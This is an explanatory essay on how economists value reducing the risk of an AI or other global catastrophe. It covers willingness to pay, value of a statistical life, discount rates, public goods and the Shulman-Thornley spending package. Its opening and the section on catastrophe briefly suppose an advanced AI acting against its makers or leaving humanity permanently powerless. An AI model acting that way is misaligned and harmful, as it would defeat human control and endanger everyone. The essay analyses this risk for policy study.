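# How much society should pay to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and how much it spends

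## What is being valued, and how a value becomes a budget

Many AI researchers, and the heads of several leading AI companies, think there is some chance that advanced AI will kill everyone or a large part of humanity. People might use it to design a virus, or a system more capable than its makers might act against them. Economists have long put a money value on reducing smaller dangers, such as polluted air or a bad road junction. In the last few years, some have used the same methods to ask how much it would be worth paying to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe.

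In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP (a country's yearly output) is justified in most of the cases he tries. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, arrives at 10% or more of yearly consumption, even with the low odds of doom that they take from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The two figures measure different quantities, since the 10% is the most that society would give up to eliminate the danger, whereas the 1% is an amount to spend, given what spending can achieve.

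### The catastrophe

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys several rival definitions and thinks it is not completely clear what the term means. Economists mostly avoid this difficulty by modelling only extinction, so that either everybody dies or nobody does. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large part of humanity without necessarily ending it.

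Modelling extinction alone keeps the mathematics simple, but a model that counts only deaths gives no weight to a future in which AI leaves everyone alive and permanently powerless.

### A town below a dam

Suppose 1,000 people live below an old dam. There is a 1% chance that it fails this year, and if it fails everyone drowns. Each resident would pay $10,000 to be rid of that 1%. Divide the payment by the risk and the result is $1 million, which is the value of a life in the economists' sense. (American agencies use about $10 million. The lower figure keeps the payments small beside the residents' incomes.)

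Willingness to pay is the most that a person or a society would give up for a given reduction in risk. To remove the town's entire risk, it is 1,000 × 1% × $1 million = $10 million. It would also be $10 million to remove a 10% chance of a smaller flood that drowned 100 residents at random, because the expected number of deaths is ten either way. As long as only people now alive count, the possibility that everyone dies adds nothing to willingness to pay beyond the expected number of deaths.

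That sum does not depend on the engineering. The town's willingness to pay is $10 million whether a bag of cement would fix the dam or nothing would.

To set a budget, the town has to know how much its spending would reduce the risk. Suppose engineers can strengthen the dam in stages, each costing $1 million and halving the remaining risk.

| Stage | Risk before | Risk after | Worth to the town | Cost |
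|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.25% | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.125% | $1.25 million | $1 million |
| 4 | 0.125% | 0.0625% | $0.625 million | $1 million |

The town should buy three stages and stop. The optimal budget is the amount at which one more dollar buys risk reduction worth one dollar. Because the town can only buy whole stages, it can't spend exactly that amount. If it could buy safety by the dollar, it would stop at about $2.8 million.

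The town would pay up to $10 million for complete safety but should spend only $3 million. Of the $7 million difference, $1.25 million is the value of the remaining 0.125% risk, which would cost more to remove than its removal is worth. The other $5.75 million is surplus that the residents keep, because the early stages are worth far more than they cost. The optimal budget can never exceed the willingness to pay for complete safety, because the town would then spend more than it could possibly gain.

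The effectiveness of the engineering changes the budget but not the willingness to pay. If each stage removed 90% of the remaining risk, the town should buy only one, since the second would be worth $0.9 million, less than its $1 million cost. If each removed 20%, it should buy four. If each removed 5%, even the first would be worth only $0.5 million, so the town should buy none. Safety work that is more effective for its cost can therefore justify a smaller budget than mediocre work, and work that is too weak justifies none. Jones gets zero spending for the same reason when the extinction risk is low and the means of reducing it are weak.

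Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* compares a world with risky AI to one in which AI is certain to turn out well but costs a fixed share of consumption every year, forever. The highest share worth paying is a willingness to pay. The paper compares it with actual spending, which is close to zero, and calls the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". That conclusion also assumes that the money would in fact remove risk. The town with the hopeless dam is right to spend nothing, even though its willingness to pay is $10 million.

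### Accepting a risk in return for growth

Now suppose a company offers to build a plant beside the town that would make everyone richer but might blow up and kill them all. If residents would gain $30,000 each, and value avoiding each percentage point of risk at $10,000, they should accept a risk of up to 3%.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks this kind of question about AI. If AI raised growth to something like 10% a year but might also end humanity, when should society continue developing it, and when should it stop? His 2025 paper takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A high tolerance for risk doesn't justify a small safety budget. A town could rightly accept the plant at a 3% risk and still find it worth several million dollars to reduce that risk to 1%.

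### The falling value of a dollar

The calculations for the town use a fixed price for risk, which is reasonable when the payments are small. A fixed price fails when the payment is a large share of income or the potential gain is enormous wealth, because an extra dollar adds less to people's welfare the more they already have. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of consumption.

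Relative risk aversion measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. In the standard formula, that value is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption and γ (gamma) is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. The same rule limits safety spending, because the value of a dollar rises as people give up consumption. If γ is 2, people who gave up half their consumption to pay for safety would value an extra dollar four times as much as before.

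The effect on the growth question is stronger still. In *The A.I. Dilemma* welfare in a given year is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

for γ other than 1. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū is there to make life better than death. When γ is above 1, welfare can never rise above ū however rich people become. Jones measures consumption in units of today's American average and sets ū so that a year of life is worth six years of that consumption. With γ at 2 this makes ū equal to 7, so welfare today is 6 and welfare with infinite riches is 7. Anyone who gambles with extinction for the sake of wealth alone is staking six to win one.

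The rule for the optimal budget can now take its general form. In Jones's 2025 model a person divides income between consumption c and safety spending x, and the best division satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

The left side is the welfare lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much that dollar reduces the probability of extinction, V is the welfare of the life that follows if the catastrophe doesn't happen, and β discounts V because that welfare lies in the future. The reasoning is the same as in the dam example, but with welfare in place of dollars.

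### The discount rate

The size of β depends on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future welfare counts for less than present welfare. Official rates usually apply to money, which is also discounted because people in future will probably be richer and an extra pound will do less for them. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), which British officials use to appraise public projects, sets a rate of 3.5% a year. Half a percentage point is for impatience. One point is for "catastrophic risk", a term the guidance uses more loosely than we did above, to cover unpredictable disruptions, such as natural disasters, that an appraisal normally leaves out. The remaining two points are for rising incomes, calculated by multiplying 2% expected growth by an "elasticity of marginal utility" of 1, which plays the same role as γ.

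The Treasury discounts effects on life and health at 1.5% a year instead of 3.5%. It leaves out the two percentage points that reflect rising incomes, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as people get richer. A benefit 30 years away keeps 64% of its value at 1.5% and 36% at 3.5%.

Experts disagree about these numbers and governments change them. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommends a standard rate of 3%, an elasticity of 1.25, and a special rate of 1.5% for projects that insure society against disaster, such as pandemic preparedness. In the United States, the White House budget office told agencies in 2003 to use both 3% and 7%, then replaced these with 2% in 2023 (summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell). It withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 guidance, according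 to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. A dollar of benefit 30 years away is worth 55 cents today at 2% and 13 cents at 7%.

The discount rate matters less when the danger is near and only living people count. Jones puts the catastrophe about ten years away and discounts by roughly 1% a year, which reduces the value of what survives by about a tenth. The rate matters far more if descendants also count.

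The risk of disaster can raise or lower the discount rate. Freeman and Groom lower it by half a percentage point because people who may face a severe slump want to save, and investments that pay out during the slump are especially valuable. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that extinction risk should raise the rate because nobody would be left to benefit from the savings. They distinguish this from the risk of individual death, which people can partly or fully hedge against by having children. They conclude that a rising threat of extinction weakens people's reasons to spend money on preventing it.

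The town example helps show when this paradox holds. Suppose that after the danger from the dam has passed, a volcano has a 50% chance of destroying the town, and nobody can prevent it. The people saved by repairing the dam would then have only a 50% chance of surviving the volcano, so each stage of repair is worth half as much as before, and the optimal budget drops from three stages to two. If instead the risk from the dam doubles to 2%, willingness to pay also doubles, and the budget rises to four stages. The paradox is therefore strongest when much of the danger can't be reduced by spending.

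### Why nobody pays enough alone

The town's budget is the right one for the town. It doesn't follow that anybody in it will pay.

A strengthened dam is what economists call a public good. Paul Samuelson gave the modern definition in 1954, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*: each person's use of such a good "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that ...". One resident's safety from the flood doesn't reduce her neighbour's, and the town can't protect only the residents who paid. Samuelson's own examples, in a 1955 paper excerpted in Knowledge Ecology International's *Social Goods*, were an outdoor circus and national defence. Safety from an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone fits the description about as well as anything could.

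The efficient amount of goods of this kind is reached when the value of one more unit, added up across everyone who benefits, equals the cost of that unit. This rule is now known as Samuelson's condition. James Buchanan, in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, points out that it covers ordinary goods too. Your loaf of bread is worth nothing to anyone else, so the sum is just its worth to you, and the market provides the efficient amount without intervention.

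In the dam example, the market doesn't provide the right amount of safety. The first stage cuts each resident's risk by half a percentage point, which is worth $5,000 to her and $5 million to all 1,000 residents together. Each dollar she puts into that stage returns about $5 to the town but only half a cent to her, so she keeps it. Everyone else does the same, and the town's risk stays at 1%, although three stages would have left it $5.75 million better off. This can happen even if nobody is ignorant or reckless. Asking people what safety is worth to them doesn't solve the problem either, because anyone whose bill depends on the answer has a reason to understate it.

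A tax of $3,000 a head solves it and gives each resident a risk reduction worth $8,750. But taxes can distort what people do, and Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls the adding-up condition the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis only for taxes that don't. If raising a dollar costs the residents $1.30, say because some of them work less, the third stage is no longer worth buying.

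Suppose the town were split into two self-governing districts, roughly as the world is split into nations. One has 700 people and the other 300, and each cares only about its own residents. The larger district would buy two stages by itself, since the second is worth $1.75 million to its residents and the third only $875,000. The smaller district then buys nothing, because the third stage is worth only $375,000 to its residents. The town ends up with two stages instead of three, and the larger district pays for both. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, similarly concluded that individual nations will tend to underinvest in reducing the risk of global disasters, because reducing it is a global public good.

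AI companies are in a similar position. A company setting its safety budget has reason to count the harm to its own owners, staff and customers, who are a small part of everyone a catastrophe would kill. Jones thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement would leave some people better off and nobody worse off. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

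## The value of a statistical life, and its limits for large risks

The $1 million per life in the dam example was made up. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from how much people pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death, or how much extra pay they accept to slightly increase it. Jones's case for spending a large share of GDP on AI safety starts from the VSL.

*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page that answers common questions about the method, gives a simple example. If 100,000 people say they would pay an average of $100 each to lower their chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10 million in total and could expect one fewer death. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $10 million. EPA warns readers not to interpret this as the amount a person would pay to avoid certain death.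 It has proposed replacing the term with a value per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which would be $10 in this example.

### Wages, smoke detectors and surveys

Most of the evidence comes from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Workers who take the riskier job accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Dangerous work is often dirty or unpleasant too, so researchers have to use statistics to estimate how much of the extra pay is for the danger. The people who mind danger least are also the most likely to take dangerous jobs, which lowers the estimate.

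Researchers can also estimate the value of a statistical life from purchases. Suppose a smoke detector costs $20 a year and cuts its owner's annual risk of dying in a fire by 1 in 500,000. Anyone who buys it for that reason values a statistical life at $10 million or more, while anyone who understands the offer and declines it values one at less. Researchers can also ask people what they would pay, as in EPA's example, though respondents don't have to actually pay it.

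EPA bases its own figure on 26 estimates, listed in its guidelines for economic analysis (EPA 2024). Twenty-one come from wages, five from surveys and none from purchases. In 2022 dollars, they range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. EPA fits a curve to them and uses its mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million. The studies date from 1974 to 1991, and EPA concedes that they may reflect obsolete preferences and that the wage studies may contain considerable measurement error. EPA has adjusted the figure for inflation and rising incomes but not for any research since 1997, according to *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, an article in the magazine *Resources*.

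The current table in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because the department raises its value each year with prices and real incomes. For 2022, it gives $12.5 million, compared with EPA's $10.7 million for the same year. The "about $10 million" used in the literature on AI risk is therefore now somewhat low by official standards, although estimates in the underlying studies vary far more than the agencies' values do.

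Agencies don't always apply the official VSL. In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on deaths avoided by limiting fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. It said its past estimates were too uncertain, as Hirji reported in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, but it still counts the cost to industry. The recommended VSL has not changed. *Extending the Domain of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi, 2020) describes an older inconsistency, that agencies use the VSL to decide how strict a safety rule should be but impose penalties far below the VSL on companies whose violations kill someone.

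### One per cent of $10 million

Jones applies the VSL to AI by multiplying it by the risk of death. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's income, since American GDP is about $85,000 per person and consumption about $56,000.

A payment this large relative to a year's income seems less strange when we consider that it protects all the years a person has left. A 40-year-old American can expect to live about 40 more years, which makes each one worth $250,000, or roughly four and a half times a year's consumption. A year of life can be worth more than the consumption in it because people would pay far more than the market price for basic food and shelter. Jones also spreads the payment over the years before the danger arrives. If that is 10 to 20 years, $100,000 comes to between $5,000 and $10,000 a year, and he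 suggests that spending 5–10% of income could be appropriate, before adjusting for how well the spending works.

All the uncertainty in the VSL carries over to the payment. The payment is $142,000 with the Department of Transportation's latest value, $13,400 with the lowest of EPA's 26 estimates, and $302,300 with the highest.

### When the payment gets large

A more basic problem, which better wage studies wouldn't fix, is that the VSL is usually based on changes in risk much smaller than 1%. *Valuing COVID Mortality Risks*, from Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science, gives a typical change as a cut of 1 in 10,000 in a person's yearly chance of dying, which is a hundredth of a 1% risk. EPA's regulations usually change yearly risks by 1 in 1,000 at most, or a tenth of a 1% risk.

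Multiplying the VSL by the size of a risk reduction assumes that people would pay the same amount for each further reduction, even though a dollar is worth more to people who have already given up much of their consumption. At a fixed VSL of $10 million, a person would pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk of death and $10 million to avoid certain death, but hardly anyone has $10 million. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, explains that the VSL is a marginal rate, and that the standard model implies it falls as the reduction in risk grows.

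Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, have a formula for how much it falls. Let L be the payment at a fixed price, as a multiple of one year's consumption. The share of that year's consumption that people would really give up is

s = 1 − [1 + (γ − 1)L]^(1/(1−γ))

where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With γ at 2, the value they use, this simplifies to s = L/(1 + L). For a 1% risk, L is $100,000 divided by $56,000, or 1.79, so s is 1.79/2.79, which is 64%. The table applies the formula to a range of risks, with a VSL of $10 million.

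| Reduction in risk of death | Payment at a fixed price | Payment out of one year's consumption | Share of that consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $980 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $8,500 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $36,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 10 | $1,000,000 | $53,000 | 95% |

For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the size the evidence covers, multiplying the risk by the value of a statistical life gives a payment that is off by 2%. The same calculation overstates the payment almost threefold for a risk of 1 in 100 and about nineteenfold for a risk of 1 in 10.

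Most of the error at 1% comes from making people pay within a single year. If they had ten years, they would pay $10,000 a year at a fixed price (the second row of the table), and the formula lowers this only to $8,500. Over the decade they would give up $85,000 instead of $100,000, ignoring discounting and growth. For a 10% risk, the correction is still severe over ten years. People would pay about $360,000 instead of $1 million, which is 64% of their consumption each year. So a fixed price is a tolerable approximation for a 1% risk that is a decade away, but a bad one if the risk is much larger or much closer.

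The corrected figures are also extrapolations, since no wage study shows people giving up 64% of their consumption for safety. The result depends on γ. The share for a 1% risk in a single year rises to 83% if γ is 1 and falls to 53% if γ is 3. Diminishing marginal utility keeps the figures from becoming absurd, but the payment is still very large in either case.

### Dying alone and dying with everyone

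A VSL study measures what people pay to lower their own risk of death when everyone around them would survive. An AI catastrophe might kill them all. As in the dam example, this difference doesn't matter to someone who cares only about her own survival.

Most people care about others, so dying is worse for them if others die too. A woman who dies in a factory accident leaves her house to her children, but if everyone dies, she loses her children as well and nobody can use the house. EPA says that in many studies people will pay more for a measure that also protects others, and that most environmental policy deals with shared risks.

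Not all of this extra willingness to pay should be added to the total. Suppose a resident of the town wants her neighbour to be well off by his own standards. A stronger dam makes him safer, but he has to pay tax for it. If the last dollar he pays buys safety that he values at exactly a dollar, making him buy more doesn't improve his life, so her concern for him is no reason to increase the budget. Her concern does count if she cares about his survival but not his wealth, as a parent might with a grown-up son. Surveys seldom make it easy to distinguish these two kinds of concern.

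People may also dislike some ways of dying more than others. EPA's guidelines list eight features that affect how people perceive a risk, including whether it is voluntary, controllable, new, man-made or catastrophic. The wage studies mostly cover risks that workers chose to take, whereas few of the people AI might kill will have had any say in building it. Hammitt thinks the VSL is plausibly higher for risks that are dreaded, uncertain, catastrophic and ambiguous, which describes AI at least as well as the virus he was writing about. But EPA finds no consensus on the size or even the direction of these effects. Its scientific advisers thought the evidence was strong enough to adjust the VSL only for the timing of a risk and for income growth.

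Using the ordinary VSL for extinction is therefore a choice made for lack of a better alternative. If the VSL is wrong for this purpose, it is probably too low, even without counting the generations who would never be born.

### Richer and poorer countries

The $10 million figure is American, but most of the people a global catastrophe would kill are not. Poorer people pay less for safety because they need the money for other things. How much less depends on the income elasticity of the VSL, which is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. EPA's guidelines mention three values, 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0. For a country with a tenth of American income, these values imply a VSL of $8.3 million, $4 million and $1 million respectively.

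The first two are hard to believe here. With an elasticity of 0.40, someone who lives on $8,500 a year would pay $40,000, nearly five years' income, to avoid a 1% risk, while an American would pay little more than one year's income. EPA uses these elasticities to project American values forward as incomes grow. Its advisers did not endorse using them to compare richer and poorer people at one point in time, let alone countries. The old wage studies don't settle the matter either. In EPA's table, estimates by the same two researchers in the same year were $1.34 million for the United States, $7.39 million for Australia and $17.02 million for Japan, and differences in income are far too small to explain those gaps.

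If the value of a statistical life has an income elasticity of 1, reducing a given risk is worth the same share of income in every country. A US result expressed as a percentage of GDP would then apply to poorer countries too, but the dollar amount would not. If the elasticity is above 1, both the dollar amount and the share are lower in poorer countries.

American agencies avoid the issue at home by using one VSL for rich and poor. Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, shows that this equal treatment doesn't always help the poor. People who would pay $10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death have a VSL of $1 million. If their country's official VSL is $10 million, the government values that protection at $100 per person. They benefit if the government pays for it, but if they have to pay for it themselves, they may be made to spend up to $100 on something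 worth $10 to them. Likewise, poor countries would gain from a worldwide AI safety budget that rich countries financed, but could lose from one that charged every person on Earth an amount based on the American VSL.

### Covid-19 as a test

These calculations can be compared with the pandemic, which killed 1.3 million Americans. Jones puts the mortality rate at around 0.3%, although 1.3 million is closer to 0.4% of the population. Over the same period, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity. Jones describes this loss as what the country "spent" (Jones's quotation marks) against the virus, and suggests that a danger at least as large from AI could deserve a comparable effort.

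Hall and colleagues had asked in June 2020 what it would be worth to avoid the deaths altogether. At a fixed price, their answer is

L = δ × v × LE

where δ is the share of the population that the virus would kill, v is the value of a year of life in units of a year's consumption, and LE is the number of years that the average victim would otherwise have had left. They set v at 6, by dividing EPA's $7.4 million (in 2006 dollars) by 40 years of remaining life and then by consumption of $31,000. They set LE at 14.5, since the virus mostly killed old people. For δ they tried 0.81%, from the early Imperial College London study, and 0.44%, based on antibody tests in Indiana. Then they corrected the result with the formula used above.

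| Mortality | Fixed price | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44% | 38.4% of a year's consumption | 27.7% |
| 0.81% | 70.5% | 41.3% |

The correction reduces the smaller payment by more than a quarter and the larger one by over 40%. Raising or lowering v by one changes the 27.7% figure by about three percentage points.

Jones's 2025 paper reports this result as 28% of GDP. The original result is 28% of one year's consumption, or roughly 18% of GDP, because American consumption is about two-thirds of GDP.

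Hall and colleagues translate their 41% into $6.1 trillion and contrast it with Luigi Zingales's estimate of $65 trillion for the same pandemic. Zingales assumed 7.2 million deaths, compared with their 2.7 million, and assumed each victim would otherwise have lived 50 more years. He also did not correct for diminishing marginal utility.

The victims' age matters as much as the correction. If each had lost 40 years instead of 14.5, the 28% would have been 51%. The EPA doesn't recommend this adjustment for age, because it assumes that every year of life has the same value, which some studies contradict. With the adjustment, however, the comparison with Covid-19 understates the case for AI safety. Extinction would kill the young along with the old, so an extinction risk of only 0.16% would take away as many expected years of life as a 0.44% mortality rate from the virus.

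The 28% is what people would give up to avoid all the deaths, but 0.3% still died despite the 4% loss of output. Comparing the 28% with the 4% therefore doesn't show that America paid too little. Any safety gained from the lost output should be measured by how many more people would have died without any precautions, which nobody observed.

Nobody chose the 4% loss of output. Millions of people stayed away from shops and restaurants, governments ordered closures, and statisticians measured the total loss afterwards. Some of it came from sickness and confusion and protected nobody. A country that contained the virus early could lose much less output and save many more lives than one that acted late. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones (2020), in *Macroeconomic Outcomes and COVID-19*, found large differences between places, with comparatively few deaths in South Korea, Japan, Germany and Norway.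 Jones himself writes that there is "little sense" that the 4% was optimal and doesn't want to dwell on the analogy, but his conclusion still assumes that spending the 4% made sense.

The lost output is also a different kind of cost from a safety budget. GDP falls when a restaurant closes because its waiters stop producing anything, but engineers whom a government hires to make AI safer just produce something else, so GDP need not fall, although people have less to consume. The closest thing in the pandemic to AI safety research was vaccine development, which the 4% leaves out because it counts as output.

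## Cost-benefit cases for paying to prevent extinction

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of the book, summarises his argument that all four deserve more thought and action than they get. According to Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, his rule of thumb is that spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability.

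In a talk reported by Reason magazine, Posner estimated the cost of a terrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. By Posner's rule, that would be the right amount if the chance of an attack were 1 in 500,000 a year.

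The rule gives a willingness to pay, not a budget. Posner's values are also hard to reconcile. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, and a hostile critic in Mises Daily thought it absurd to price extinction at all. The figure is lower than his cost for the plague, although extinction would kill the plague's 100 million American victims and everyone else, so it can only make sense as a minimum. His probabilities were open to challenge too. When a writer for The Harvard Crimson asked Harvard physicists about Posner's figure of 600 expected deaths from an accelerator disaster, they unanimously rejected it.

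Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated that preventing an asteroid impact large enough to kill everyone would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved, as the Lifeboat Foundation reported. The figure is low because he counts everyone who would live in future if humanity survived. But he also cites a calculation that leaves out almost all of those people. It found that even if humanity had only a generation left, ordinary valuations of life would justify spending $32 billion a year on asteroid defence. The United States was spending $4 million a year on detection.

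### A package for the United States

The fullest case that counts only ordinary benefits to Americans comes from Carl Shulman, an adviser to the foundation Open Philanthropy, and the Oxford philosopher Elliott Thornley. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), argue roughly as follows:

1. There is a chance of about 1.85% that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI will cause a global catastrophe in the next decade. A global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people.
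2. A package of measures against these dangers would cost the US government less than $400 billion over the decade.
3. The package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. A reduction of that size is worth at least $646 billion to Americans.
5. The government should pay for measures that are worth more than they cost, so it should pay for these.

The risk figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. The chance of at least one of these is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. For an American, that means about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

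Ord's figures don't quite measure what Shulman and Thornley need. His 10% for AI includes futures in which people permanently lose control but stay alive. Not every nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, and Shulman himself expects a milder nuclear winter than the research he and Thornley cite. But Ord's 3% leaves out pandemics that kill 5 billion people but from which humanity eventually recovers. These errors don't directly change the value of the package, which depends on how far it reduces the risk, not on the initial risk. The 1.85% matters mainly because it makes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points easier to believe.

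Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, as in President Biden's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| A network to detect new pathogens in wastewater and waterways | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
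| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total cost up to $400 billion. AI accounts for more than half of the risk Ord estimates but only 3% of the cost.

To value the package, they multiply the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk by 5/9, since at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would die. They then multiply by 330 million Americans, which gives about 181,500 American lives saved on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this for ten years at 7% leaves $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost.

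Nearly every assumption here is pessimistic. The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, and 7% was the highest official discount rate. The calculation also assumes that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end, and it excludes foreign lives. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if benefits to the next generation are excluded.

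The calculation also avoids most of the problems with using the VSL for large risks. It values a reduction of about 1 in 1,800 in each American's chance of dying over a decade, at a cost of about $1,200 per person, so nobody has to give up half of their consumption.

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the risk reduction than 0.1. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with that estimate, a 3% discount rate and the department's main VSL of $11.8 million. The table shows the effects of the valuation and the risk reduction separately.

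| Valuation | Benefit ÷ cost at 0.1 points | Benefit ÷ cost at 0.5 points | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million, 7% | 1.6 | 8 | 0.062 points |
| $11.8 million, 3% | 4 | 20 | 0.025 points |

Switching to the more usual valuation multiplies the ratio by 2.5, and assuming a larger reduction multiplies it by five.

The package can fail a cost-benefit test under a stricter valuation. Health researchers often use a limit of $50,000 for each year of healthy life that a treatment adds. Shulman and Thornley consider that figure out of date and calculate that at $100,000 a year, the 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, just above the cost. At $50,000 it would be worth half as much and the package as a whole would fail the test, though they believe many of its measures would still pass.

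### One world in a thousand

The weakest premise is that the $400 billion package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say they don't have the space to defend it fully. They ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours that differ in everything we are unsure about, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which they call "a low bar".

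A reduction of 0.1 percentage points means preventing catastrophe in one of every 1,000 worlds. Putting it this way makes the claim easier to picture but provides no evidence for it. How much the package has to achieve relative to the original risk depends on how large that risk is. If it is 1.85%, catastrophe happens in 18 or 19 of every 1,000 worlds, and the package has to save one of them, which seems modest for $400 billion. If the risk is 0.2%, catastrophe happens in two, and the package has to save half of them.

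The package could also add risk, which has to be subtracted from the risk it removes. For example, a laboratory developing vaccines against dangerous viruses could leak a virus. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures.

Shulman and Thornley's claim is hard to check against past experience. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* uses the world's spending on asteroids and climate change to try to estimate the price of a 0.01% cut in extinction risk. Asteroids are among the best understood of these dangers, but the chance that one over 10 km wide hits the Earth in a given century is only about 0.0001%, so removing that danger would achieve a thousandth of what Shulman and Thornley claim for their package. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the minister and economist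 Andrew Leigh accepts that nobody can specify such probabilities as an actuary would. He would still keep cost-benefit analysis because he sees no other disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

A better defence is to justify the parts of the package separately. Shulman and Thornley argue in a footnote that the pandemic measures are worth buying even if they only help against pandemics like Covid-19. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would only have to prevent one in five to achieve that reduction. This argument justifies over 90% of the package's cost without assuming anything about extinction.

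That leaves $10 billion for AI, which has to pay for itself by reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. On the pessimistic valuation, it does so if the risk falls by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% a century is about 1% a decade, so removing less than one six-hundredth of the risk from AI would be enough. To reject the spending, a sceptic has to believe that the risk is hundreds of times lower than Ord thinks, that $10 billion of safety work would achieve almost nothing, or some mixture of the two.

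There are reasons to hold the second belief. Nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes, and some of it might even help companies build dangerous systems sooner. But the first $10 billion would have to achieve so little to be worth spending that this belief needs a strong argument behind it. Shulman and Thornley test only one package of a fixed size, so their calculation doesn't show whether the next $10 billion, or the hundredth, would be worth spending, or what the optimal budget would be.

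### What a democracy can ask of its voters

Longtermists, who think it especially important that the far future goes well, often argue that extinction would be very bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots". RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) gives an example. If 3 quadrillion people are still to be born and each life is worth only $50,000, extinction would cost $150 quintillion. That would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on stopping asteroids, over nine times the value of the world economy.

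A government that took the longtermist argument seriously might build underground colonies, pay scientists not to work on risky technologies, and cut Social Security and medical care to pay for this, but voters would soon vote it out. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to ask governments only for policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, which starts from what citizens are willing to pay. They also object to counting future lives and then applying a spending limit meant for present ones, as they think Matheny does.

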